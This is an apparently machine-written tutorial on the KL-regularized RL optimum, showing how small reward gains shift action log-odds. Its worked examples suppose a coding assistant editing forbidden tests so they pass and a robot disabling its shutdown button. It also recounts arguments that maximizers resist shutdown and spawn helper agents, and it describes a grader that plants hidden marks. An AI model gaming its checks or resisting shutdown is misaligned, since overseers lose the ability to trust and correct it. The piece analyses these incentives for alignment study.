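# The optimal policy under a KL penalty: how reward gains shift the odds of an action

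## What does the KL penalty ask of a policy, and what are log-odds?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers who apply it to a language model often subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

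Suppose that in some situation breaking a rule earns slightly more reward than keeping it. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would break the rule every time, however small the difference in reward. Under a KL penalty, how often the optimized policy breaks the rule depends on the size of that difference, the weight of the penalty, and how often the earlier version of the model broke the rule.

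How often a model fails has to be stated as a number, because "rarely" can mean very different rates. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may receive billions of queries, which makes even a one-in-a-million failure a large risk. A billion queries would produce about a thousand failures at that rate, and about a million if the rate were one in a thousand.

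### The objective

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) applies this definition to language models, where the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and a reward function assigns the response a number. That number may come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. The KL penalty measures how far the policy departs from a fixed reference policy, written π_ref. The reference policy is usually the model just before reinforcement learning, after training on example responses.

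For a single situation the objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward that the policy π earns. Training averages this quantity over many prompts. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

with the sum running over all actions a. In words: draw actions from the new policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average. The logarithm is the natural one, so the result comes out in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.718; a doubling is 0.69 nats and a tenfold increase 2.30. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

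The weight β is the amount of reward the penalty subtracts for each nat of divergence from the reference, so a small β means a weak penalty. If β is 0.1, a policy one nat away from the reference needs an average reward more than 0.1 above the reference's to score higher after the penalty.

### One divergence by hand

Take a coding assistant whose instructions forbid it to edit the tests that check its work. To keep the arithmetic short, give it two actions, keeping the rule and breaking it, and let the reference policy break it 1% of the time. Now consider a new policy that breaks it 10% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is

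0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.0858 + 0.2303 = 0.1445 nats.

The first term is negative because the policy has become slightly less likely to keep the rule, and the second is larger because the policy has become ten times more likely to break it.

Say that breaking the rule earns 0.1 more reward than keeping it, and that β is 0.1 as well. The move from 1% to 10% then raises the average reward by 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 and incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 0.1445 = 0.0144. It is a bad trade. A smaller move is a good one:

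| Probability of breaking the rule | KL from the reference (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.1 | Extra average reward | Net change in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | +0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.1445 | 0.0144 | 0.0090 | −0.0054 |
| 50% | 1.614 | 0.1614 | 0.0490 | −0.1124 |
| 100% | 4.605 | 0.4605 | 0.0990 | −0.3615 |

The best policy for these numbers lies between 2% and 10%. It breaks the rule more often than the reference does, and still seldom.

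The KL penalty is asymmetric. If the reference policy breaks a rule 1% of the time, a policy that never breaks it is only 0.01 nats from the reference, while one that always breaks it is 4.6 nats away. The penalty is an average over the new policy's own actions, so actions it never takes don't contribute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the KL term as penalizing increases in the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. The penalty is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference.

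However, the penalty measures only distance from the reference, whatever the reference does, and the formula contains no term for the rule. If the reference had edited the tests half the time, the same penalty would keep the new policy's rate of editing near one half and counteract training meant to eliminate the habit.

Language models have too many possible responses to sum over, but the divergence is an average under the new policy, so developers can estimate it from samples. They generate a response, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common version for language models, which spreads the penalty over the tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) and adds the reward at the end of the response.

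### Why language-model training took up the penalty

The idea is older than its use on language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to control theory in the mid-2000s, when Todorov and Kappen independently studied problems with this kind of penalty.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the KL penalty to networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory, with a penalty for leaving the original network's distribution. They added the penalty because they distrusted the reward. A handful of hand-written rules cannot capture what makes a melody good, and the original network had learned much of what the rules left out. They also tried the method on strings that encode drug-like molecules.

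*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots that learned from signals such as the sentiment of a person's replies and the length of the conversation. Dialogue models were known to collapse into a few dull, repeated answers. The logarithm of the ratio in the penalty splits into two parts, and both work against this collapse. One favors words that were likely under the original model, and the other favors spreading probability over many words.

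The form now standard for language models appeared in the same year. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 against a reward model, a network that had learned from human comparisons which of several texts people prefer. They used the penalty partly to preserve variety and partly to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable. The reward model was trained on text resembling the original model's output, and its errors can be large on very different text, so a policy that only maximizes its score may drift toward text it overrates. In their task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant, because human judges rated only the style of a continuation, such as how cheerful it was. The researchers wrote that optimizing a sentiment score without any constraint would lead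 to incoherent text.

An accident in the same project shows the limits of that protection. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, with the net effect that training favored the lowest-rated content while the regularization still pulled the model toward natural language. The instructions had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the output fluent throughout, but it didn't stop the policy from moving to content that was presumably uncommon in the original model's output, because the reward for moving was large enough, and how large it must be can be calculated.

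The reasons these papers give for the penalty concern fluency, variety and faulty rewards. The penalty also limits how often a policy takes rare actions with slightly higher reward, but this is a by-product. Not every developer still uses the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it, and Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, lists recipes that set β to zero for reasoning models and tool-using agents.

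### Other letters for the weight

Some papers weight the KL penalty by the inverse of the β used here. Zhao and colleagues write the penalty as (1/β) · KL, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, and their β of 20 is a β of 0.05 here. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η for the same inverse weight and calls it the inverse temperature. *Sequence Tutor* uses the objective E[r]/c − KL. Multiplying it by the positive constant c gives E[r] − c · KL, which has the same optimal policy, so c corresponds to β here.

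β can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward and doubles β, the best policy stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's samples, so a β from their paper applies only to rewards on a similar scale. Reward divided by β, which is measured in nats, is the quantity to compare across papers.

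### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for rare events. The step from 50% to 51% and the step from 0.1% to 1.1% are both one percentage point, but the first barely changes how often something happens and the second makes it eleven times as frequent. Log-odds handle this better. The odds of an action with probability p are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens over the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

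log-odds = log( p / (1−p) )

An action with probability 1/2 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are negative for less likely actions and positive for more likely ones. When a policy has many actions, the log-odds between any two are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Log-odds are measured in nats, like the KL divergence.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) | Probability after adding 1 nat |
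|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 23.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 2.67% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 0.271% |
| one in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 | 2.7 in a million |

For rare actions, the log-odds are almost equal to the logarithm of the probability, so each tenfold drop in probability lowers them by 2.3 nats. An action with a probability of 1% is 4.6 nats below even odds, and one with a probability of one in a million is three times as far below, at 13.8 nats, although both look close to zero on a chart of percentages.

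The last column shows the effect of adding one nat to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.718 in every row. This raises the probability by 23 percentage points at 50%, by less than two points at 1%, and by less than two ten-thousandths of a point at one in a million. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, the probability rises by about p(1−p) times that amount. That product is 0.25 at even chances, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about a millionth when p is one in a million. The product is just as small near certainty, where an extra nat raises 99% only to 99.6%.

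The same product appears in common training algorithms. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) show in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that when answers are marked only right or wrong, one widely used method gives each prompt an effective weight of p(1−p), where p is the model's current success rate on it. Prompts that the model almost never solves therefore contribute little to each update. This weighting affects how fast the model learns, with or without a KL penalty.

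Log-odds are convenient for the penalized objective because the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β), which adds a constant to the log-odds between any two actions. That constant is the difference in their rewards divided by β. In the coding example, the reward gain and β were both 0.1, so the constant is one nat, and the row for 1% shows that the best policy breaks the rules 2.67% of the time.

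## Why is the best policy the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β)?

For a given situation, exactly one policy maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where

Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

Under the best policy, each action's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the sum of these products over all actions so that the probabilities total one. The sum, Z, is called the normalizing constant and equals the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β).

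The coding assistant breaks the rule 1% of the time under the reference policy. If keeping the rule earns zero reward and breaking it earns β, the products are 0.99 for keeping it and 0.01 × 2.718 = 0.0272 for breaking it. They sum to Z = 1.0172, so the optimal policy breaks the rule with probability 0.0272 / 1.0172 = 2.67%, the same as the log-odds calculation gave.

### The proof

The proof needs some algebra and one inequality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same proof for language models.

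Start by writing the penalty as an average over the policy's own actions, so that it sits inside the same sum as the reward:

J(π) = Σ π(a) · [ r(a) − β · log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ]

The reward r(a) is the same number as β · log exp(r(a)/β). Substituting this and merging the two logarithms gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / ( π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ) )

By the definition of π*, the product π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) equals Z · π*(a). The factor Z is the same for every action and the probabilities π(a) sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

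J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · log Z doesn't depend on π, so the policy affects the objective only through its divergence from π*. This differs from the divergence in the penalty, which compares π with π_ref.

The inequality is Gibbs' inequality: a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If we set x = π*(a)/π(a) and average over actions drawn from π, the left side becomes −KL(π ‖ π*), and the right side is at most zero because the probabilities π*(a) sum to one.

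Since π* is itself a policy and reaches the value β · log Z, it is optimal. It is the only optimal policy, because every other policy has a positive divergence from π*. By the identity, any policy π scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the optimum. In the coding example, with β at 0.1, a policy that never edits the tests scores 0.0027 below the optimum. One that edits them 2% of the time scores only 0.0001 below it, even though its rate is a quarter lower than the optimal 2.67%. The objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a training run can come very close to the best score while the frequency of a rare action is still far from optimal.

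When training averages the objective over many prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately. Each one has its own Z.

### The same result by calculus

Lagrange multipliers give the same answer. Add the term μ · (1 − Σ π(a)) to the objective, where the multiplier μ enforces that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − β · log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − β − μ = 0

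Solving for π(a) gives π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) times a factor that is the same for every action, and this factor must be 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. This point is the maximum because the objective is strictly concave, since the average reward is linear in the probabilities and the subtracted KL divergence is strictly convex.

The equation also implies that, under π*, the reward minus the penalty, r(a) − β · log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ), equals β · log Z for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, shifting a little probability toward that action would raise the objective. A high-reward action therefore gains probability until its penalty, which grows with its probability, offsets the extra reward.

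Dymetman derives the optimum from one identity for differences between KL divergences and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The derivation uses no multipliers or derivatives.

### Conditions

β has to be above zero, because the formula divides by it. With no penalty, any policy that takes only the highest-paid actions is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what this means for a language model: if one response has the highest reward, the optimal model produces that response and nothing else. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since a model that always gives one answer no longer expresses variety or uncertainty.

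Z has to be finite, and it always is when there are finitely many actions with finite rewards, as for a language model with capped response length. With infinitely many actions, an upper bound on the reward is enough, as Dymetman notes. Some unbounded rewards make Z infinite, and the objective then has no finite maximum.

The result also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over actions. A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly, whatever its parameters. The identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of them is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail. The reward may define a bad π*, or the network may approximate a good π* badly.

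### Actions the reference never takes

If π_ref(a) is zero, π*(a) is also zero, because multiplying zero by exp(r(a)/β) gives zero for any finite reward. This agrees with the infinite penalty on such actions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies the objective to problems such as maze navigation, explicitly requires the policy to be zero wherever the default policy is zero.

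An action with a positive reference probability and a finite reward keeps a positive probability, however low the reward. Only a reward of minus infinity makes its probability zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Its target distribution gives every response containing a curse word probability zero and scales up all the others by a common factor, so their relative frequencies don't change.

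For language models, exact zeros matter less than very small probabilities. The usual output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so exact zeros arise mainly from rounding or from sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

### Three actions worked in full

Suppose the coding assistant faces a failing test and can fix the code, ask the user for help, or edit the tests. Editing the tests is forbidden, but the scoring program gives it a slightly higher reward because the tests then pass at once. The calculation below uses β = 0.1.

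| Action | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 0.900 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 19,823.8 | 97.74% |
| Ask the user | 0.099 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 295.1 | 1.46% |
| Edit the tests | 0.001 | 1.2 | 162,755 | 162.8 | 0.80% |
| Sum | 1 | | | Z = 20,281.7 | 100% |

Editing the tests has the highest reward, but its probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.8%. It remains less likely than asking the user, which has the lowest reward. Asking the user becomes less likely than before, and most of the probability it loses goes to fixing the code.

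The optimal policy's score is β · log Z = 0.1 × 9.917 = 0.9917, which is an average reward of 0.9987 minus a penalty of 0.0069 (figures are rounded). The reference policy has an average reward of 0.9804 and no penalty, so optimization raises the score by about 0.011. An assistant that always edited the tests would get a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.1 × log 1000 = 0.691, for a score of 0.509.

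We can also check that every action has the same reward after subtracting its penalty. Editing the tests has become 8.02 times as likely, so its penalty is 0.1 × log 8.02 = 0.208, which reduces its reward from 1.2 to 0.992. Fixing the code has become 1.086 times as likely, so its penalty is only 0.008, which reduces its reward from 1.0 to 0.992. Asking the user has become less likely, so its penalty is negative, and subtracting it raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.992.

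When β is reduced to 0.01, the 0.2 reward advantage of editing the tests over fixing the code multiplies the odds of editing them by exp(20), about 485 million, compared with exp(2), about 7.4, at β = 0.1. This easily outweighs a reference probability 900 times smaller, so the optimal assistant edits the tests 99.9998% of the time and fixes the code about twice in a million cases.

### From a very strong penalty to a very weak one

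| β | Fix the code | Ask the user | Edit the tests | β · log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as β → ∞ | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.980 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.12% | 0.982 |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 1.5% | 0.80% | 0.992 |
| 0.03 | 53.4% | 0.007% | 46.6% | 1.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002% | almost 0 | 99.9998% | 1.131 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.2 |

As β grows without limit, r(a)/β goes to zero and exp(r(a)/β) goes to one for every action, so the optimal policy approaches the reference. The quantity β · log Z approaches the reference policy's average reward.

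For the other limit, where β goes to zero, we can divide every product by exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the actions the reference takes with nonzero probability. Among these actions, any with reward r_max keeps its reference probability as its weight. Each of the others has its reference probability multiplied by exp(−(r_max − r(a))/β), which goes to zero. All the probability therefore ends up on the actions with reward r_max, and β · log Z approaches r_max. If several actions tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, so the limit is one particular policy among the many that are optimal with no penalty.

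As β decreases from one limit to the other, an action's probability can rise and then fall. Between β = 1 and β = 0.1, fixing the code gains probability from the lower-reward option. It loses that probability again once β is small enough for the rare, higher-reward action to dominate. A developer who loosened the penalty step by step and watched only the most common behavior would at first see it become more reliable.

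### Uniform references and rewards without outside information

If the reference gives each of k actions the same probability 1/k, that factor cancels and the optimal policy is exp(r(a)/β) divided by the sum of exp(r/β) over all actions. This is the softmax with temperature β. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is log k minus the entropy of the policy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability), so the objective amounts to reward plus β times entropy. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the assistant would edit the tests 86.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% in the worked example, where only the reference is different.

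*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies a case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability of a response, so it adds no outside information. The factor exp(r/β) is then the reference probability raised to the power 1/β, and the optimal policy is proportional to the reference probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. At β = 1 the formula squares the probabilities, so the probability of editing the tests would fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

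### Where the formula comes from

In statistical physics, the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Replacing −E with reward and kT with β gives the softmax above. The quantity β · log Z corresponds to negative free energy, and the statement that π* maximizes the objective is a form of the Gibbs variational principle. Physicists usually write β for 1/kT, the inverse of its meaning here, which may be one reason why the meaning of β varies across reinforcement learning papers.

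The control theorists Todorov and Kappen derived the formula by minimizing the cost of controlling a system. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states when uncontrolled. A controller may change the probabilities of the next state, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. To minimize the total cost, the controller multiplies the uncontrolled probabilities by z(x′) = exp(−v(x′)) and normalizes them, where v(x′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state x′ onward.

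The gain was mainly computational. Finding v normally means solving the Bellman equation, which contains a minimization over all possible controls in every state. With a KL cost that minimization has an exact solution, and the equation becomes linear in z:

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, and p(x′|x) is the uncontrolled probability of moving from x to x′. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) derives this by the same rearrangement as the proof above, with the sum over next states in place of Z. The state cost q can be any function, as Todorov (2009) emphasizes, so the exponential form comes from the KL cost and not from a special choice of rewards. Kappen derived related results using path integrals, a technique from physics.

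*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) brought the same form into robot learning. It sets a fixed limit on each update's KL divergence from the previous behavior, instead of a penalty with a fixed weight. The solution again reweights the old distribution by exp(estimated advantage/temperature). The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, so the algorithm computes it from the data, whereas in a penalty method the developer chooses β.

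In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) presents the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. He introduces a variable that is either 1 ("optimal") or 0, and defines the probability that it is 1, given an action, as exp(reward). This requires rewards of at most zero, which can be arranged by subtracting the highest reward from all of them without changing the optimal policy. Conditioning on the value 1 then multiplies the prior probability of each action by exp(reward). Levine uses a uniform prior and notes that any other prior can go into the reward instead. Here, that means adding β · log π_ref(a) to the reward and applying the ordinary softmax. At β = 0.1, the added term lowers the reward for editing the tests from 1.2 to 0.51 and the reward for fixing the code only from 1.0 to 0.99.

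Korbak and colleagues applied this reading to language models, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Training by reinforcement learning is then variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence to it. They conclude that the KL penalty is essential to the method and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. The algebra supports the equivalence but doesn't settle that argument, because treating exp(r/β) as evidence is a definition and doesn't change the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states and notes that it is mathematically the same proof that justifies variational inference. According to Dymetman, researchers on language models largely rediscovered results already known in control theory.

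### Reading a reward off a policy

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β · log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β · log Z

In the three-action example, β times the log-ratio is 0.008 for fixing the code, −0.192 for asking the user and 0.208 for editing the tests. Adding β · log Z = 0.992 to each gives the original rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2.

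For a language model, Z is a sum over all possible responses and takes a great deal of computation to estimate. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Human preference data consist of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward with β times the log-ratio and trained the language model directly to predict which response people had chosen. Their method, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

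One experiment compared direct preference optimization with other methods at continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the known reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, direct preference optimization earned the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with the same objective, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The optimal policies for different values of β earn the most reward possible at their divergence, so the PPO runs must have ended some distance from π*.

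A policy determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt multiplies all the products and Z by the same factor, so π* stays the same. Someone who doesn't know β can recover only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, divided by β.

Such a reward also need not have been used in training. Any policy that takes the same actions as the reference, in whatever proportions, is optimal for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies this to a model whose parameters never change. It appends words such as "Concise" or "Direct" to a user's prompt, treats the model with the longer prompt as the new policy, and computes the reward that this policy implies. It then searches for the words that most raise the log-probability of the user's preferred responses relative to the rejected ones.

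## How much does a small reward gain change the choice, compared with always taking the best action?

In logarithms, the formula for the optimal policy reads

log π*(a) = log π_ref(a) + r(a)/β − log Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in this form. Subtracting the equation for one action, b, from the equation for another, a, cancels log Z:

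log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two actions equal their log-odds under the reference plus their difference in reward divided by β. In the three-action example, the reference fixes the code 900 times as often as it edits the tests, so the log-odds in favor of fixing the code are 6.8 nats. Editing the tests has a reward 0.2 higher, which reduces those log-odds by 2 nats at β = 0.1. The result is 4.8 nats, or odds of about 122 to one in favor of fixing the code. This calculation doesn't require Z or the third action.

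GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to explain why reinforcement learning often leaves a model with little variety. The ratio between two actions' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and at a β of 0.001 a single solution gets almost all the probability. Actions with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at any β. If the reference writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, even under a weak penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because they want varied answers, but it also prevents a forbidden action from becoming more likely relative to permitted actions with the same reward.

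### Raising one reward

Now raise the reward of a single action by δ and leave the others alone. Write w for that action's product π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β), and S for the sum of the products of all the other actions. The action's probability is w/(w + S), so its odds against everything else are w/S. The raise multiplies w by exp(δ/β) and doesn't touch S:

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ/β

This is exact for any number of alternatives, whatever their rewards. Their probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

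The old log-odds can come from the reference or from a policy that is already optimal for some other reward. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in the second way to study an AI grader that leaves a hidden mark on any model trained on its scores. The grader adds 5% of the maximum score to good answers that have a chosen feature, such as a style of quotation marks, and subtracts 5% from good answers with the opposite feature. Under a KL penalty, the log-odds between two answers move by the difference between their adjustments, divided by β. In experiments with one feature at a time, the trained models' agreement with the grader's hidden preference rose by 6 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

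Li and colleagues warn against putting their training β into the formula. Their algorithm, GRPO, standardizes the rewards within each group of sampled answers, so that β doesn't apply to the raw scores.

### Slope and scale

How fast does the probability itself move? The factor p(1−p), which converts small changes in log-odds into changes in probability, is the derivative of p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)) with respect to the log-odds L. Each unit of reward adds 1/β to L, so

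dp/dr = p(1−p)/β

The slope of the action's probability p with respect to its reward is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4β). When the action is nearly certain, the other actions have little probability left that could shift to it. When the action is rare, they have plenty, but a small reward gain multiplies the action's odds by only a modest factor, which adds little to a small probability. At β = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at p = 1/2 and 0.099 at p = 1%, so the same small gain raises the probability about 25 times as much at even odds.

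The slope gives a good estimate only for small gains. At β = 0.1, a gain of 0.3 raises the probability of an action from 1% to 16.9%, while a straight line at the initial slope would give about 4%. The estimate is too low because the slope rises as the action becomes more likely.

β matters only relative to the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. If a developer awards 10 points for a passed test instead of 1 and leaves β unchanged, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward. Standardizing rewards can also weaken the penalty, even if nobody intends it. If half the answers in a group earn 1.00 and half earn 1.01, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 increases the gap from 0.01 to 2.

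An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action makes the same choice if every score is multiplied or divided by a million. Its choice between two actions depends on the sign of the reward gain from one to the other, not its size.

### The argument that any gain is enough

In a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a well-known argument about agents that always take the best action. He described a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot never finishes this task, because pouring in more water can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable, and a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

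The same reasoning applies to a button that suspends the robot. The robot may build other agents to carry on filling the cauldron in case something happens to it. Even without a drive to survive, it has a reason to do this because the extra agents slightly raise the probability of a full cauldron. If the robot expects more utility with the button unpressed, it tries to stop people from pressing it. If it expects more with the button pressed, it presses the button itself or provokes the programmers into doing so.

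An answer in the 2011 LessWrong forum thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* makes the more general claim that a utility maximizer treats any rule limiting its utility as an obstacle, and that a smart enough one finds a way past it.

The design advice that follows is the non-adversarial principle, that an advanced AI and its operators should, by design, never come into conflict. It comes from *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, which was an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. Developers shouldn't run a computation that searches for ways around a safeguard and rely on it finding none. An AI told to fetch coffee will, if it is capable enough, also search for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If developers block this reasoning in one place, it tends to reappear in another. The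 principle still allows physical barriers, much like a nuclear plant's containment shell, but the plan should never depend on them. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the corollary that the AI should have no incentive to change how a safety measure operates.

The step from "defeating the restriction gains something" to "the agent defeats it" relies on a particular choice rule. Let δ be the expected reward of the best way around a safeguard minus that of the best plan that respects it. The hard maximizer's probability of going around it is

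- 0 if δ is negative,
- 1 if δ is positive,

and at exactly zero it has no preference. All of the change happens at a single point, which is why the sign of δ settles the matter and its size doesn't count.

The jump also explains why one of the remedies in Yudkowsky's talk required exact equality. Researchers tried to add a correction to the robot's utility that would make its best prospects equal with the button pressed and unpressed. Nearly equal would not have been good enough, since a hard maximizer acts on a difference of a millionth. The attempt failed because the correction cancelled out whatever the robot stood to lose by disconnecting the button, so the robot acted as if the button would never be pressed.

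With only these two plans to choose from, the optimal policy under the KL penalty goes around the safeguard as often as the reference does when δ = 0. As δ changes, this probability changes smoothly, with no jump, and never faster than 1/(4β) per unit of reward. A positive δ therefore implies only that the probability is above the reference rate.

The jump returns as β goes to zero. With even starting odds, δ must increase by 4.4β to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.0044 at β = 0.001. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for whole policies, too, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model as β shrinks. For example, if the reference model breaks a rule 1% of the time and breaking it earns 0.01 more, a policy that always breaks it earns 0.0099 more on average and is 4.6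 nats away. After the KL penalty, that policy scores higher than the reference model only when β is below about 0.002.

One of Arbital's reasons for the principle still applies under a KL penalty. The article also warns that a very capable system may search strategies its designers never imagined. This concern doesn't depend on a small reward gain switching the choice, because a strategy nobody imagined may bring a large gain.

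### A gain of one hundredth

Suppose the operators have a 1% chance of pressing the cauldron robot's button before the cauldron is full, and the robot otherwise always succeeds. Disabling the button then raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99% to 100%, a gain of 0.01 in expected utility. Suppose also that the robot chooses under a KL penalty, with a reference policy that disables the button either half the time or 1% of the time.

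| Gain from disabling | Hard maximizer | β = 0.1, reference 50% | β = 0.1, reference 1% | β = 0.001, reference 50% | β = 0.001, reference 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0% | 47.5% | 0.91% | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 0 | no preference | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 50.25% | 1.01% | 73.1% | 2.67% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 52.5% | 1.10% | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, the gain of 0.01 adds 0.1 nats to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.105. The robot still seldom disables the button, about once in 91 times instead of once in 100. At β = 0.001, the same gain adds ten nats and multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the robot almost always disables the button, even though the reference left it alone 99 times in 100. The hard maximizer disables the button every time in both rows with a positive gain.

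Even a weak penalty can keep the robot from always taking the best action. In the row for a gain of 0.001, where the operators would press the button once in a thousand runs, the robot with the 1% reference disables the button 2.67% of the time at β = 0.001. With no penalty, it would always disable the button. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates how large δ/β must be before one option takes nearly all the probability. The required ratio is larger when that option is rarer in the reference.

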